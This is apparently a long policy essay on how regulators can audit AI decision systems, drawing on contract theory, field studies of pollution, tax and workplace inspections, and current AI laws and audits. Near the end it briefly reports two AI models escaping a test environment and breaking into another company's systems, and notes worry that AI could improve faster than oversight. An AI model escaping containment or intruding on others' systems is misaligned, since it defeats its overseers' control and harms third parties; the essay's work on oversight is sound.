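No real claims model behaves quite like this. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that the result requires an unusual kind of probability. Under ordinary probabilities, a long enough rule can usually approximate an event as closely as the parties like. But a regulator can publish only fairly short rules, and these will miss some failures and include many correct decisions.

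The parties in this model know how likely *Z* is, but nobody knows the odds of a failure that nobody has imagined. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) surveyed models of unforeseen events and noted that hurdles remained before economists could apply them to contracts.

### Why the missing description might not matter

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that people who can forecast their possible payoffs, and the probability of each, need not describe future events in advance. They can write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Under certain conditions, they do as well this way as if they had described every event beforehand.

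One of their examples is a buyer who doesn't yet know which good he will need. The contract lets the seller describe a good later, and the buyer either accepts it at a fixed price or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller will describe the right good, because the buyer would reject any other.

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) shows how a contract can also draw out facts that only the two parties know. In an invented example, a good is worth 100 to the buyer, but he claims it is worth 60 because the price depends on his answer. The seller can challenge him. The buyer then pays a fine and must choose between going without the good and buying it for 80. Someone who valued it at 60 would go without, so the buyer exposes his lie by buying it. A seller who challenges an honest buyer pays twice the fine. The buyer therefore tells the truth, even though nobody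 described the good in advance.

A regulation built on this idea would set out what a developer owes for each amount of harm and leave until later the question of what went wrong. It would work as well as a regulation that fully described the model's behaviour in advance only if the theorem's conditions held for a regulator and a developer.

Both sides must be able to forecast their payoffs. An insurer that has handled appeals and settlements for years may be able to do this for a claims model. Forecasting is much harder for a new kind of system whose worst outcome is outside anyone's experience, and Maskin concedes that such forecasts "may well be too much to expect".

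The theorem also assumes that both sides learn afterwards what happened. A regulator doesn't, which is why it needs inspections. Maskin and Tirole conjecture but don't prove that describing events in advance would still make no difference if one side knew more than the other. Their challenges also need someone who knows the truth, and a patient who believes that a wrongful denial was correct won't challenge it.

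The parties must also keep to the contract. The seller's fine for a false challenge has to go to an outsider, because the buyer would otherwise gain by making a valid challenge fail. But when the fine falls due, both parties would rather cancel the contract and split the money than pay the outsider. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) is Hart and Moore's reply to Maskin and Tirole. As Maskin describes their model, renegotiation and a vast number of possible events make even the cleverest contract no better than none.

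Maskin replies that this result holds only if people are indifferent to risk. If the seller dislikes risk, his fine can be a coin toss that decides whether he pays the buyer a large sum or the buyer pays him the same sum. The risk punishes the seller, but the buyer gains nothing on average. But a regulator could hardly fine a company by tossing a coin, and it usually faces a cap on fines and pressure to settle.

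The most important condition for audits concerns hidden effort. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widget comes out blue if he worked and red if he shirked. The colour doesn't affect anyone's welfare. If the parties foresaw the colours, the contract could pay only for blue widgets, and a worker who did his job would bear no risk. If they didn't, they can't rely on each other to reveal the colour truthfully later, so the contract has to pay by quality, which depends partly on luck. The theorem therefore doesn't cover evidence of effort, which the parties have to describe in advance.

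A developer's test logs resemble the colour of the widget in that, once a failure has harmed people, they don't change how much anyone has lost. But they show whether the developer looked for the failure. By this reasoning, a regulator doesn't have to describe the failures in advance, but it must specify the records it will want to see.

### Checking the whole policy before deployment

A model is also easier to check in advance than the people it replaces. Gillis and colleagues point out that nobody can fully describe a human decision-maker's policy before the decisions begin, so a regulator has to set rigid rules beforehand or judge the results afterwards. A trained model is a complete policy before anyone uses it, so the regulator can run it on any case and forbid its use before it harms anyone. If such checks were free and the regulator understood the model perfectly, it could in effect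 choose the policy itself.

In the lending example, a check before deployment is better than no regulation only if it costs less than 0.75 on the example's payoff scale. Checking only after a bad outcome cuts the average cost to a quarter, but a real regulator may then be too late to prevent the harm.

Having the complete policy also doesn't reveal where it fails. The auditor can check how the model handles any claim, but someone has to think of the claim, and an expert has to judge whether the answer is right. A file with just 30 yes-or-no entries can take more than a billion forms. Gillis and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows how likely each future state of the world is, and they acknowledge that the regulator may have to rely on a simplified description of a complex model, such as the summary *Ef*.

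The advantage is greater once somebody has found a failure. If the developer has kept the version of the model that failed, an auditor can run it on a thousand similar files under the same conditions to see how far the failure extends, which isn't possible with a human assessor who misread a file. Before an update, the auditor can also run old claims through the new version and ask experts to read those where the decision changes.

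### A right to inspect and a standard for judging afterwards

A regulator that can't list the failures in advance can still claim the residual right to look for them. The rule would entitle the auditor to any record that bears on a decision, rather than only to named documents, and the developer would have to justify a refusal.

The right to inspect should leave control of the model with the developer, because people invest less if others can later demand too large a share of the return. Hart and Moore describe a yacht's chef who could spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon, the only customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. He gets 80, which is less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120, so he learns it. A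 regulator that could take over a model, or pass its secrets to rivals, would similarly discourage companies from developing good ones.

The regulator also needs a way to decide whether what it finds is a failure. It could ask whether each patient received the decision that a careful reviewer with the full medical record would have made. That standard covers wrongful denials, cheaper treatments and errors nobody has yet imagined. Justice Potter Stewart, whom Al-Najjar and colleagues quote, took a similar approach in a 1964 Supreme Court case, when he wrote "I know it when I see it" about hard-core pornography instead of defining it.

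American discrimination law often works this way too. Gillis and colleagues explain that a disparity between groups prompts the inquiry, and the main question is then whether the employer had a business justification for the policy that caused it. Nobody has to list the possible policies beforehand.

A standard is less predictable than a list, and experts may disagree about how to apply it. A developer may also breach the standard through a failure it could not have foreseen, without having done anything dishonest. The regulator can allow for this by requiring the developer to compensate patients whenever a decision falls short of the standard, but fining the developer only if it knew about the failure or had not searched for it.

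### The incentive not to look

The regulator has to penalise the insurer for not searching because ignorance can be profitable. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has an unlisted failure that saves the company $2 million a year. A proper search would cost $100,000. If the insurer finds the failure and admits it, it has to repay the $2 million, so searching costs it $700,000 on average. If it doesn't search, and the auditor has only a 5% chance of finding the failure, the insurer expects to repay $30,000, so not searching saves it $670,000 on average.

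The regulator could treat ignorance as a lie, so that the insurer would repay the gain and pay an $8 million fine for any failure it had not searched for. But searching would still be worthwhile for the insurer only if the auditor had at least a 23% chance of finding the failure. This is slightly more than the 20% that deters a lie, because an insurer that stays ignorant also saves the cost of the search. The auditor may not have a 23% chance of finding a failure that nobody has described.

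The regulator can more easily check whether a search took place. It can require the developer to review a random sample of its own decisions each year, follow up complaints, and keep the results along with every version of the model. If the regulator checks these records every year, a fine of just over $670,000 for not searching is enough. Gillis and colleagues call such requirements "evaluation obligations", because a firm must show that it considered the risks but can decide for itself what to do about them. A developer could still search badly on purpose, so the auditor should reread some of the cases the developer marked as correct.

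Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related problem from a model by Aghion and Tirole. An employee has less reason to gather information if his boss may overrule him, and the boss can sometimes do better by staying uninformed, because doing so amounts to a promise not to interfere. A regulator can't stay uninformed about harm to patients, but it can make a weaker promise, such as not basing fines on anything the developer finds in a required search and then reports. This promise goes a little further than lower sanctions for self-reporting, which mainly help with failures the developer already knows about.

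### Penalties tied to harm

Fines for listed failures can make unlisted ones more common. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for what an employer can measure draw effort away from what it can't. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. An insurer that faces large fines for wrongful denials might likewise save money by approving cheaper treatments than patients need.

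A penalty that depends on the harm avoids this, because it applies whatever the cause. Gillis and colleagues note that a regulator with unlimited penalties could charge a firm the difference between the firm's profit and the regulator's own payoff. The firm would then want exactly what the regulator wants. Suppose an insurer saves $500 by choosing a cheaper treatment that does the patient $3,000 of harm. Society loses $2,500 overall, so the regulator's payoff is -$2,500. The penalty is the insurer's $500 gain minus that negative payoff, or $3,000, which equals the harm to the patient.

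The penalty must be larger if the auditor might miss the failure. With 700 such patients a year, the harm is $2.1 million. A minimum of 50 random reviews has about a 30% chance of exposing the practice, so the penalty should be about $7 million ($2.1 million divided by 0.3). A developer that had done its required search could owe only the $2.1 million, which would give it another reason to search.

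This calculation assumes that the auditor can identify the other patients once it has found one, for instance by searching the insurer's log for similar cases. If the auditor could penalise only the approvals its experts had read, the penalty for each would have to be $6 million, because the experts read only one approval in 2,000.

Penalties tied to harm also make ignorance less attractive, since the developer pays whether or not it knew about the failure. They work poorly if nobody traces the harm back to the model, or if the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. They also make the developer pay for bad luck, as in the lending example.

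### Reviews reserved for the unknown

Someone still has to find the unlisted failure. The random floor gives the auditor a chance to find it, and the auditor can also use a random sample to estimate how much remains undiscovered.

Suppose the auditor spends its whole first-year budget on 500 cases drawn at random from the insurer's 100,000 decisions, and the experts find 11 errors. One kind of error occurs three times, another occurs twice, and six kinds occur exactly once each. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next case will show a new kind, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, *N*₁, by the number of cases, *n*:

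*N*₁ / *n* = 6 / 500 = 1.2%

This works because any of the 500 cases could equally have been the one the experts read last. A case read last would have shown them a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared nowhere among the other 499, which is true of six cases. The next case comes from the same random process, so its chance of showing a new kind of failure is also about 6 in 500.

The algebra gives the same answer. If failure kind *k* occurs in a share *p*ₖ of decisions, the chance that the next case shows an unseen kind is, on average, the sum over all kinds of

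*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ

The average value of *N*₁/*n* is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which makes almost no difference when *n* is 500.

An estimate of 1.2% means that about 1,200 of the insurer's decisions each year, more than half of all the model's errors, contain errors of a kind that no reviewer has seen. The estimate is rough, with a 95% margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way. Even an estimate of zero would not prove that the list was complete, because unseen kinds of failure could still affect up to 0.6% of decisions, by the rule of three.

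Like a measured error rate, the estimate is unreliable if the auditor chose the cases because they looked suspicious. It also becomes unreliable when the model changes, since an update can introduce new failures. The auditor can run the 500 old claims through the new version, but experts must then read every changed decision, and next year's claims may differ from the old ones.

The count also depends on how the experts group the errors. The estimate equals the error rate if they treat every error as its own kind, and it is zero if they treat all errors as one kind. A workable rule is to group two errors together if a single repair would fix both. The experts should also confirm each error before counting it, because with a 3% false alarm rate, 500 reviews would produce about 15 false flags. If each looked like a new kind of error, the estimate would rise from 1.2% to 4.2%.

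After the first year, the auditor will concentrate on denials, so its overall sample will no longer be random. If it still draws cases at random within each category, it can make a separate estimate for each category, counting only kinds that appeared once in the whole sample. The second year's results might look like this.

| Category | Reviews | Errors found | Kinds seen only once | Estimated chance that the next case shows a new kind |
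|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Routine denials | 272 | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Denials of complex claims | 151 | 6 | 4 | 2.6% |
| Denials of unusual claims | 42 | 2 | 1 | 2.4% |

Four of the five errors among routine denials were of kinds the experts had seen more than once. Further reviews of these denials would mostly confirm problems the insurer should already be fixing. The auditor could move 100 of those 272 reviews elsewhere and still have a 97% chance of disproving an assertion that the model never wrongly denies a routine claim.

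Complex and unusual denials are good places for the extra reviews because they keep producing new kinds of failure, but approvals may need them more. The estimated error rate for approvals is 0%, but it comes from only 35 cases, which can't rule out a rate of 8%. If all 100 extra reviews went to approvals, the chance of detecting that the insurer had begun to approve cheaper treatments would rise from 30% to 74%.

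The auditor should therefore first give each known category enough reviews to deter a false report. It can then move the remaining reviews to categories that keep producing new kinds of failure or that it has hardly examined, starting with those where an undiscovered failure could do the most harm. Once large random samples from these categories find only repeats of earlier failures, it can return to the known failures. If the developer replaces the model, the old counts no longer apply, and the auditor should again draw more of its cases at random.

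## What field studies show about targeted and random inspection

The case for aiming most inspections at suspected failures and choosing the rest at random has so far rested mainly on theory and invented numbers. Regulators of factories, taxpayers and workplaces have tried both kinds of inspection on a large scale. Their experience mostly supports targeting, but it also shows that the results depend heavily on what inspectors target and what happens after they find a violation. None of these studies covered inspections of AI systems, so the lessons for AI audits are inferences.

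### Factory inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to test whether more inspections would reduce pollution. Starting in August 2009, the regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for 480 plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. Another 480 plants served as a comparison. In a supplement, Duflo and colleagues explain that the officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group a plant belonged to, so a bad reading should have had the same consequences in both.

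Pollution hardly fell with the extra inspections. In one of the supplement's comparisons, about 60% of readings met the legal limit without them, and they raised that share by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The small improvement came mainly from plants that would otherwise have been just above the limit but were instead just below it.

The regulator already knew roughly which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers, random inspections found many more plants above one or two times the limit but no more above five or ten times. The regulator punished only the worst polluters, sometimes by shutting them down,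 so an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if it had been inspected every day. The supplement's figures imply that officials took no action about 70% of the time even when a plant's last reading was more than five times the limit. For an ordinary violator, the fine *F* in the formula for the minimum inspection probability was therefore close to zero, and with a fine that small, no inspection probability is high enough to deter violations.

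Duflo and colleagues also built a model of the regulator's decisions and fitted it to data from the experiment. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted at its own discretion reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody tested extra targeted visits in the field.

For an AI regulator, the study supports letting auditors who know a developer choose most of the targets. The audit contract can fix the number of reviews and the minimum to be chosen at random. The study also suggests that random reviews will deter little if the regulator acts only on scandals. An insurer that wrongly denies 2% of routine claims is like a plant slightly above the limit. Finding its errors will change little unless the insurer at least has to pay those claims.

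A single pass mark has a similar weakness. If the regulator penalised only error rates above 3%, an insurer at 3.2% would have good reason to improve slightly, but one at 8% might decide that reaching 3% was too expensive.

The Gujarat regulator could target well because it had visited the same plants for years. An auditor of a newly deployed model has no such history, but does have a better record of what the model did. The insurer's log lists every decision, whereas the Gujarat inspectors had to judge a year of emissions from a couple of half-hour visits. However, a log entry doesn't show whether a denial was wrong, the way a pollution reading directly shows whether a plant broke the limit.

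### Income that nobody else reports

An auditor without a history can still ask which facts someone other than the developer would report. A Danish experiment suggests that this third-party reporting matters a great deal. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

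Evasion was close to zero for income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported, and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on the rest.

These results help explain why so few Americans cheated when the tax authority audited only about 2% of them. Much of the reason seems to be lack of opportunity, one of the explanations that Graetz and colleagues offered.

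By the same reasoning, expert reviews add most to an AI audit where nobody outside the audited company reports the figure being checked. Clerks can check the number of denials against the letters that hospitals and patients received, but nobody outside the insurer reports how many denials of complex claims were wrong. The regulator could also create new third-party reports, for example by having hospitals send it the denials they dispute.

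Those reports would be less reliable than an employer's because a hospital gains when an insurer pays a claim, while an employer normally gains little by misstating a worker's pay. A salary is also a matter of record, but honest physicians can disagree about whether a treatment was necessary. Someone should therefore read the file on a disputed denial before the auditor counts it as an error.

The Gujarat researchers also sent letters to plants shortly before their final survey, reminding them of the emission limits. These letters had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. The two settings differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the theory that people respond more to the chance of an inspection than to being reminded of the rules.

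### Predicting where an inspection will help

Neither experiment settles whether an inspector should go where violations are most common or where a visit would change the most. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared these two aims using inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

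OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. One of their programmes targeted dangerous workplaces outside construction and assigned some inspections by lottery. These workplaces had injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research. The foundation's *RCT of Occupational Health and Safety Administration (OSHA) workplace inspections* describes a sample of about 13,000 establishments eligible for a random inspection.

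On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries.

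*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) estimates that using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect could result in up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in benefits over a decade, with no increase in the inspection budget. OSHA had favoured workplaces with bad injury records, but a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is still among the most dangerous. The estimates come from past data, and OSHA hasn't tested the new selection rules in practice.

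The small difference between the two rules is encouraging, because an AI auditor may find it much easier to predict where a model errs than how the developer will respond. But the difference could be larger for AI, because an auditor who chose what to review by the number of errors alone would devote many reviews to wrongful approvals, which the hypothetical insurer already wants to fix.

Records are also likely to go out of date faster for AI than for factories, because a developer can replace a model overnight, while a factory may keep the same machines for years. Replacing a model could also shorten the benefit of an inspection, unless the developer tests each new version for the failures that auditors found in the last one.

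### Whom the targeting singles out

Targeting can also burden one group unfairly, even when the rule for choosing cases ignores group membership. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS doesn't record race, so it could not use race directly to select taxpayers, and the researchers could only estimate a range for the disparity.

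Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low- and moderate-income workers. The credit is refundable, meaning the IRS pays it even to people who owe no tax. Elzayn and colleagues trace the disparity among these claimants largely to a policy decision to look for overclaimed refundable credits ahead of other kinds of underpayment. They calculated that if the IRS audited the same number of claimants but chose them by total underreported tax, the share of Black taxpayers among those audited would fall and the audits would find more noncompliance. Each audit would also cost more, because more of them would examine business income and fewer would check whether a child counted as a dependant.

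So the IRS could both reduce the disparity and detect more underpayment, but each audit would cost more. An AI auditor may be similarly tempted to prefer cases that take less time to review. The next table uses the invented insurer's error rates and adds assumptions about review times and harm to patients.

| | Routine denials | Denials of complex claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 1 hour | 4 hours |
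| Error rate | 2% | 4% |
| Harm to the patient from an error | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Errors found in 100 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Harm found in 100 hours | $2,000 | $20,000 |

An auditor trying to find as many errors as possible would read only routine denials and neglect claims from patients with long medical records. These patients are often the sickest, and the auditor would uncover ten times as much harm in the same time by reading their claims.

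A tax audit burdens the taxpayer, but in this example a review of a denied claim mostly burdens the insurer and may get the patient treated. The unfairness is therefore to groups whose claims the auditor seldom reads. The auditor can check for this by comparing each group's share of the reviews with its share of the denials, though it may have to estimate group membership, as Elzayn and colleagues did.

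### Random inspections as a check on the targeting

A targeting rule that learns only from its own inspections may never correct a mistaken estimate. Suppose the insurer's model gets 5% of heart claims and 5% of back-pain claims wrong. The auditor reads ten of each and finds one error among the heart claims and none among the back-pain claims. If it then reads only heart claims, its estimated error rate for them will gradually fall from 10% towards 5%, but its estimate for back-pain claims will stay at zero because it never reads another one.

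This kind of bad luck is common, since ten back-pain claims will contain no errors about 60% of the time. Five random reviews of back-pain claims a year would give the auditor a 64% chance of finding an error within four years. Similarly, the IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, and the IRS uses the results to update the formula that selects other returns for audit.

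Random inspections also let researchers test whether targeting works. In Gujarat, they found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's choices did, so Duflo and colleagues knew the regulator had useful information. OSHA's lottery let Johnson and colleagues compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that had missed an inspection by chance. Without the lottery, they would have had trouble separating the effect of a visit from luck, because a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not an inspector comes.

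An AI auditor can run the same test within a category. Suppose it reads 50 complex denials that look suspicious and 50 drawn at random, and finds six errors in the first group and two in the second. That difference could easily be luck. If a second year gave the same result, luck would be a much less plausible explanation, and the auditor would have reason to keep its targeting rule. Such a test needn't waste many inspections on unlikely places. OSHA, for example, ran its lottery among workplaces already known to be dangerous.

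### Few developers and many copies of one error

There are enough taxpayers and workplaces for a regulator to treat some differently from others and compare the results, but there are too few AI developers. Suppose a regulator inspected 50 of its 100 insurers at random, and error rates normally varied between insurers by about 30% of the average. Even if the regulator could measure every insurer's error rate perfectly, it would miss an inspection effect as large as OSHA's 9% about two times in three. With five developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, it would have almost no chance of detecting an effect that size.

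The regulator can instead randomise within a developer, by varying which categories or months it inspects. The comparison will be less clean than in Gujarat, because a developer that repairs its model after an inspection in one category may change the model's behaviour in the others. The Gujarat regulator had to leave half of its plants without a yearly visit, but there are few enough frontier developers that an AI regulator can examine all of them each year and use targeting only to choose cases.

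The larger difference is that a model repeats its errors. A broken filter at one factory is little evidence that the filter next door is broken. But if 60 of the insurer's 100 wrongful denials of unusual claims have the same cause, a sample of 42 unusual denials has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, and a single repair could then correct all 60. Experts should therefore spend time finding the cause of an error, even if that means reading fewer files.

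A regulator can also combine evidence from companies that use the same model. If ten insurers used it in the same way, 42 reviews at each would amount to 420 reviews of one system. A fault affecting one in 200 unusual denials would have an 88% chance of appearing at least once in those 420 reviews, compared with 19% in a single insurer's 42. The regulator would need to know which version of the model each company uses, since a local software change could remove the fault at one insurer but not at the others.

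## Legal powers, penalties and independence in AI audits today

A regulator inspecting a developer needs the legal power to obtain its records and to impose fines large enough to matter. Developers also have to believe that inspections will happen, and inspectors should gain nothing from a favorable finding. The European Union's law goes furthest on powers and fines. In every jurisdiction, it is less settled who inspects and who sets the terms.

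### What the law can demand and what it can fine

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to frontier models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can also order a company to correct a problem or take a model off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao (高), 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also penalises false reports directly, since a company can be fined for giving misleading answers to a request for information.

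These powers cover the makers of general-purpose models, and the invented insurer's claims model isn't a general-purpose model. If it fell under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, the insurer would have until December 2027 to comply, and national authorities would do most of the enforcing. Gao notes that by March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

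California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, rely mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law requires regular outside audits. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, signed with a start date of January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

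The formula for the minimum inspection probability shows how much these penalties differ. Suppose a developer with a turnover of 20 billion gains 200 million by concealing a failure that would have delayed a release. Both figures are invented, and the table uses an exchange rate of one euro to one dollar.

| Law | Largest fine | Minimum probability if the developer keeps its gain | Minimum probability if it gives up the gain |
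|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 600 million | 33% | 25% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | 3 million | No probability is high enough | 98.5% |
| SB 53, or RAISE Act, first violation | 1 million | No probability is high enough | 99.5% |

A $1 million penalty can't deter a lie worth $200 million. A court might count each false statement as a separate violation, but it would have to find 200 of them to match the gain. The state laws may still work through publicity, lawsuits and the fear of stricter laws, none of which the formula includes.

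The European percentages are optimistic because they assume that the AI Office imposes the maximum fine and that an inspection always exposes the lie. If inspections exposed it only half the time, the minimum would be 67%, or 50% if the developer also had to repay the gain. If the Office imposed a tenth of the maximum fine, the developer would profit from the lie even if it were certain to be caught, unless it also had to repay the gain.

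Taking a model off the market could cost the developer far more than a fine. If it lost €2 billion in sales on top of the €600 million, the minimum would fall below 8%. But ordinary polluters in Gujarat had little to fear from the regulator's power to shut them down. A developer will likewise take the threat of a ban less seriously if it doubts that EU regulators would remove a model that thousands of European companies use.

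### Whether developers should expect an inspection

The unit that uses these powers has 36 people, Stan reports. On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents such providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then.

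In the terms of costly state verification, though, the answers to these requests are reports, and someone still has to check whether they are true. The AI Act lets the Office evaluate a model but doesn't say how many evaluations it must do or how it should choose them. A developer therefore has to guess the probability of inspection, and may guess too low. The Office could fix this without new legislation by announcing, for example, that it will test two randomly chosen claims from every provider of a systemic-risk model each year.

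A regulator can also make only limited use of a right to demand evidence if it doesn't know what to ask for. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

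The Office has opened channels for complaints from the public, from companies that build on a model, and from whistleblowers. These channels add third-party reports like those that kept Danish taxpayers honest. They will help most with failures that someone outside the company can see, or that an employee knows about and is willing to disclose, but they can't reveal a failure that nobody has noticed.

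### When the audited company pays the auditor

A regulator with few staff may leave much of the inspecting to private firms, which have their own reasons to report their findings truthfully or hide them.

Gujarat had relied on private auditors since 1996, when its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed a firm to lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

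In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, and for the other half the researchers made the following changes.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
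| Fee | Whatever the two agree | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Few | A second team re-measures a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

The second team came from engineering colleges that never competed for these plants' business. It usually arrived within a couple of weeks, unannounced, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

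Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant did not pay it. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than any change in who did the auditing.

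The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. Extra inspections by the same regulator over the same period achieved much less, so money may be better spent on making existing audits honest than on adding new ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a higher fee without back-checks leaves room for bribes, and back-checks are weak if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

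The minimum-probability formula applies to the auditor too. Suppose an audit firm expects to win a further $500,000 contract if it clears a developer that should fail, and a back-check would expose the firm 20% of the time. Even if the firm keeps the contract after being exposed, it will report honestly if exposure costs it at least $2.5 million, for example through the loss of its licence and other clients.

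In a 20% back-check of the insurer's 500 reviews, a second team rereads 100 files. If the audit firm had deliberately cleared ten wrongful denials, the second team would have an 89% chance of rereading at least one. A single disagreement wouldn't prove dishonesty, since honest experts can differ. The Gujarat pay formula averaged many readings to reduce the effect of chance differences, and an AI regulator would likewise have to judge an audit firm on its whole record.

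### Paying inspectors for the violations they find

Rewarding auditors for catching violations can undermine a good audit rule, as Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012) show in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*. In their example, the tax authority audits only firms that report income below a threshold, and does so often enough that none of them gains by lying. Firms that cheat then report exactly the threshold, so the audits never catch anyone. Auditors who earn a share of the evasion they uncover will therefore stop auditing the low reports and audit firms at or above the threshold instead. But without a reward for finding evasion, they have no reason to do the work.

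The regulator with 100 insurers would have the same trouble once every insurer reported honestly and inspections of clean reports found nothing. Inspectors paid a bonus for each error would prefer to visit the 30 insurers that admitted violations, where errors are easy to find, and insurers would soon learn that admitting violations attracts inspectors.

The practical benefit of enforcing a deterrence rule is less certain. Di Porto and colleagues examined audits by INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes. The data were consistent with auditors trying to catch as many cheaters as possible. In a simulation, a centrally enforced deterrence rule raised revenue by only about 5%, partly because the agency already collected more than 80% of the theoretical maximum. That estimate depends on their model of how firms behave, and an agency with fewer auditors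 or weaker fines might lose more without such a rule.

One way to keep inspectors motivated is to plant errors for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by Rahman (2012) in which the employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could mix files with known errors into the auditor's workload and pay a bonus for each one the auditor catches. The auditor could then earn bonuses even if the insurer's own errors disappeared. These could be the same files the regulator uses to estimate how often reviewers make mistakes.

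Delegation can also help a regulator that can't commit to carrying out audits, because a manager's pay can give him a reason to do the ones the regulator would be tempted to skip. In Melumad and Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment*, a government that promises to meet publicly verifiable totals but controls the details itself does worse than one that delegates the details to a manager paid on the same totals.

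Pay based on totals works for a manager whose choices affect them. Di Porto and colleagues point out that one inspector among hundreds barely affects the totals, so such pay gives that inspector little motivation. A regulator could therefore pay the head of the audit programme for completing the promised number of inspections in each category, and pay the inspectors for their accuracy on back-checked and planted files. Neither would earn more by finding violations in one place than in another.

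### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed recent outside review at a frontier developer took place by agreement. From August to October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The question matters because AI that helps build its successors could improve faster than anyone can oversee it.

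METR's team put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

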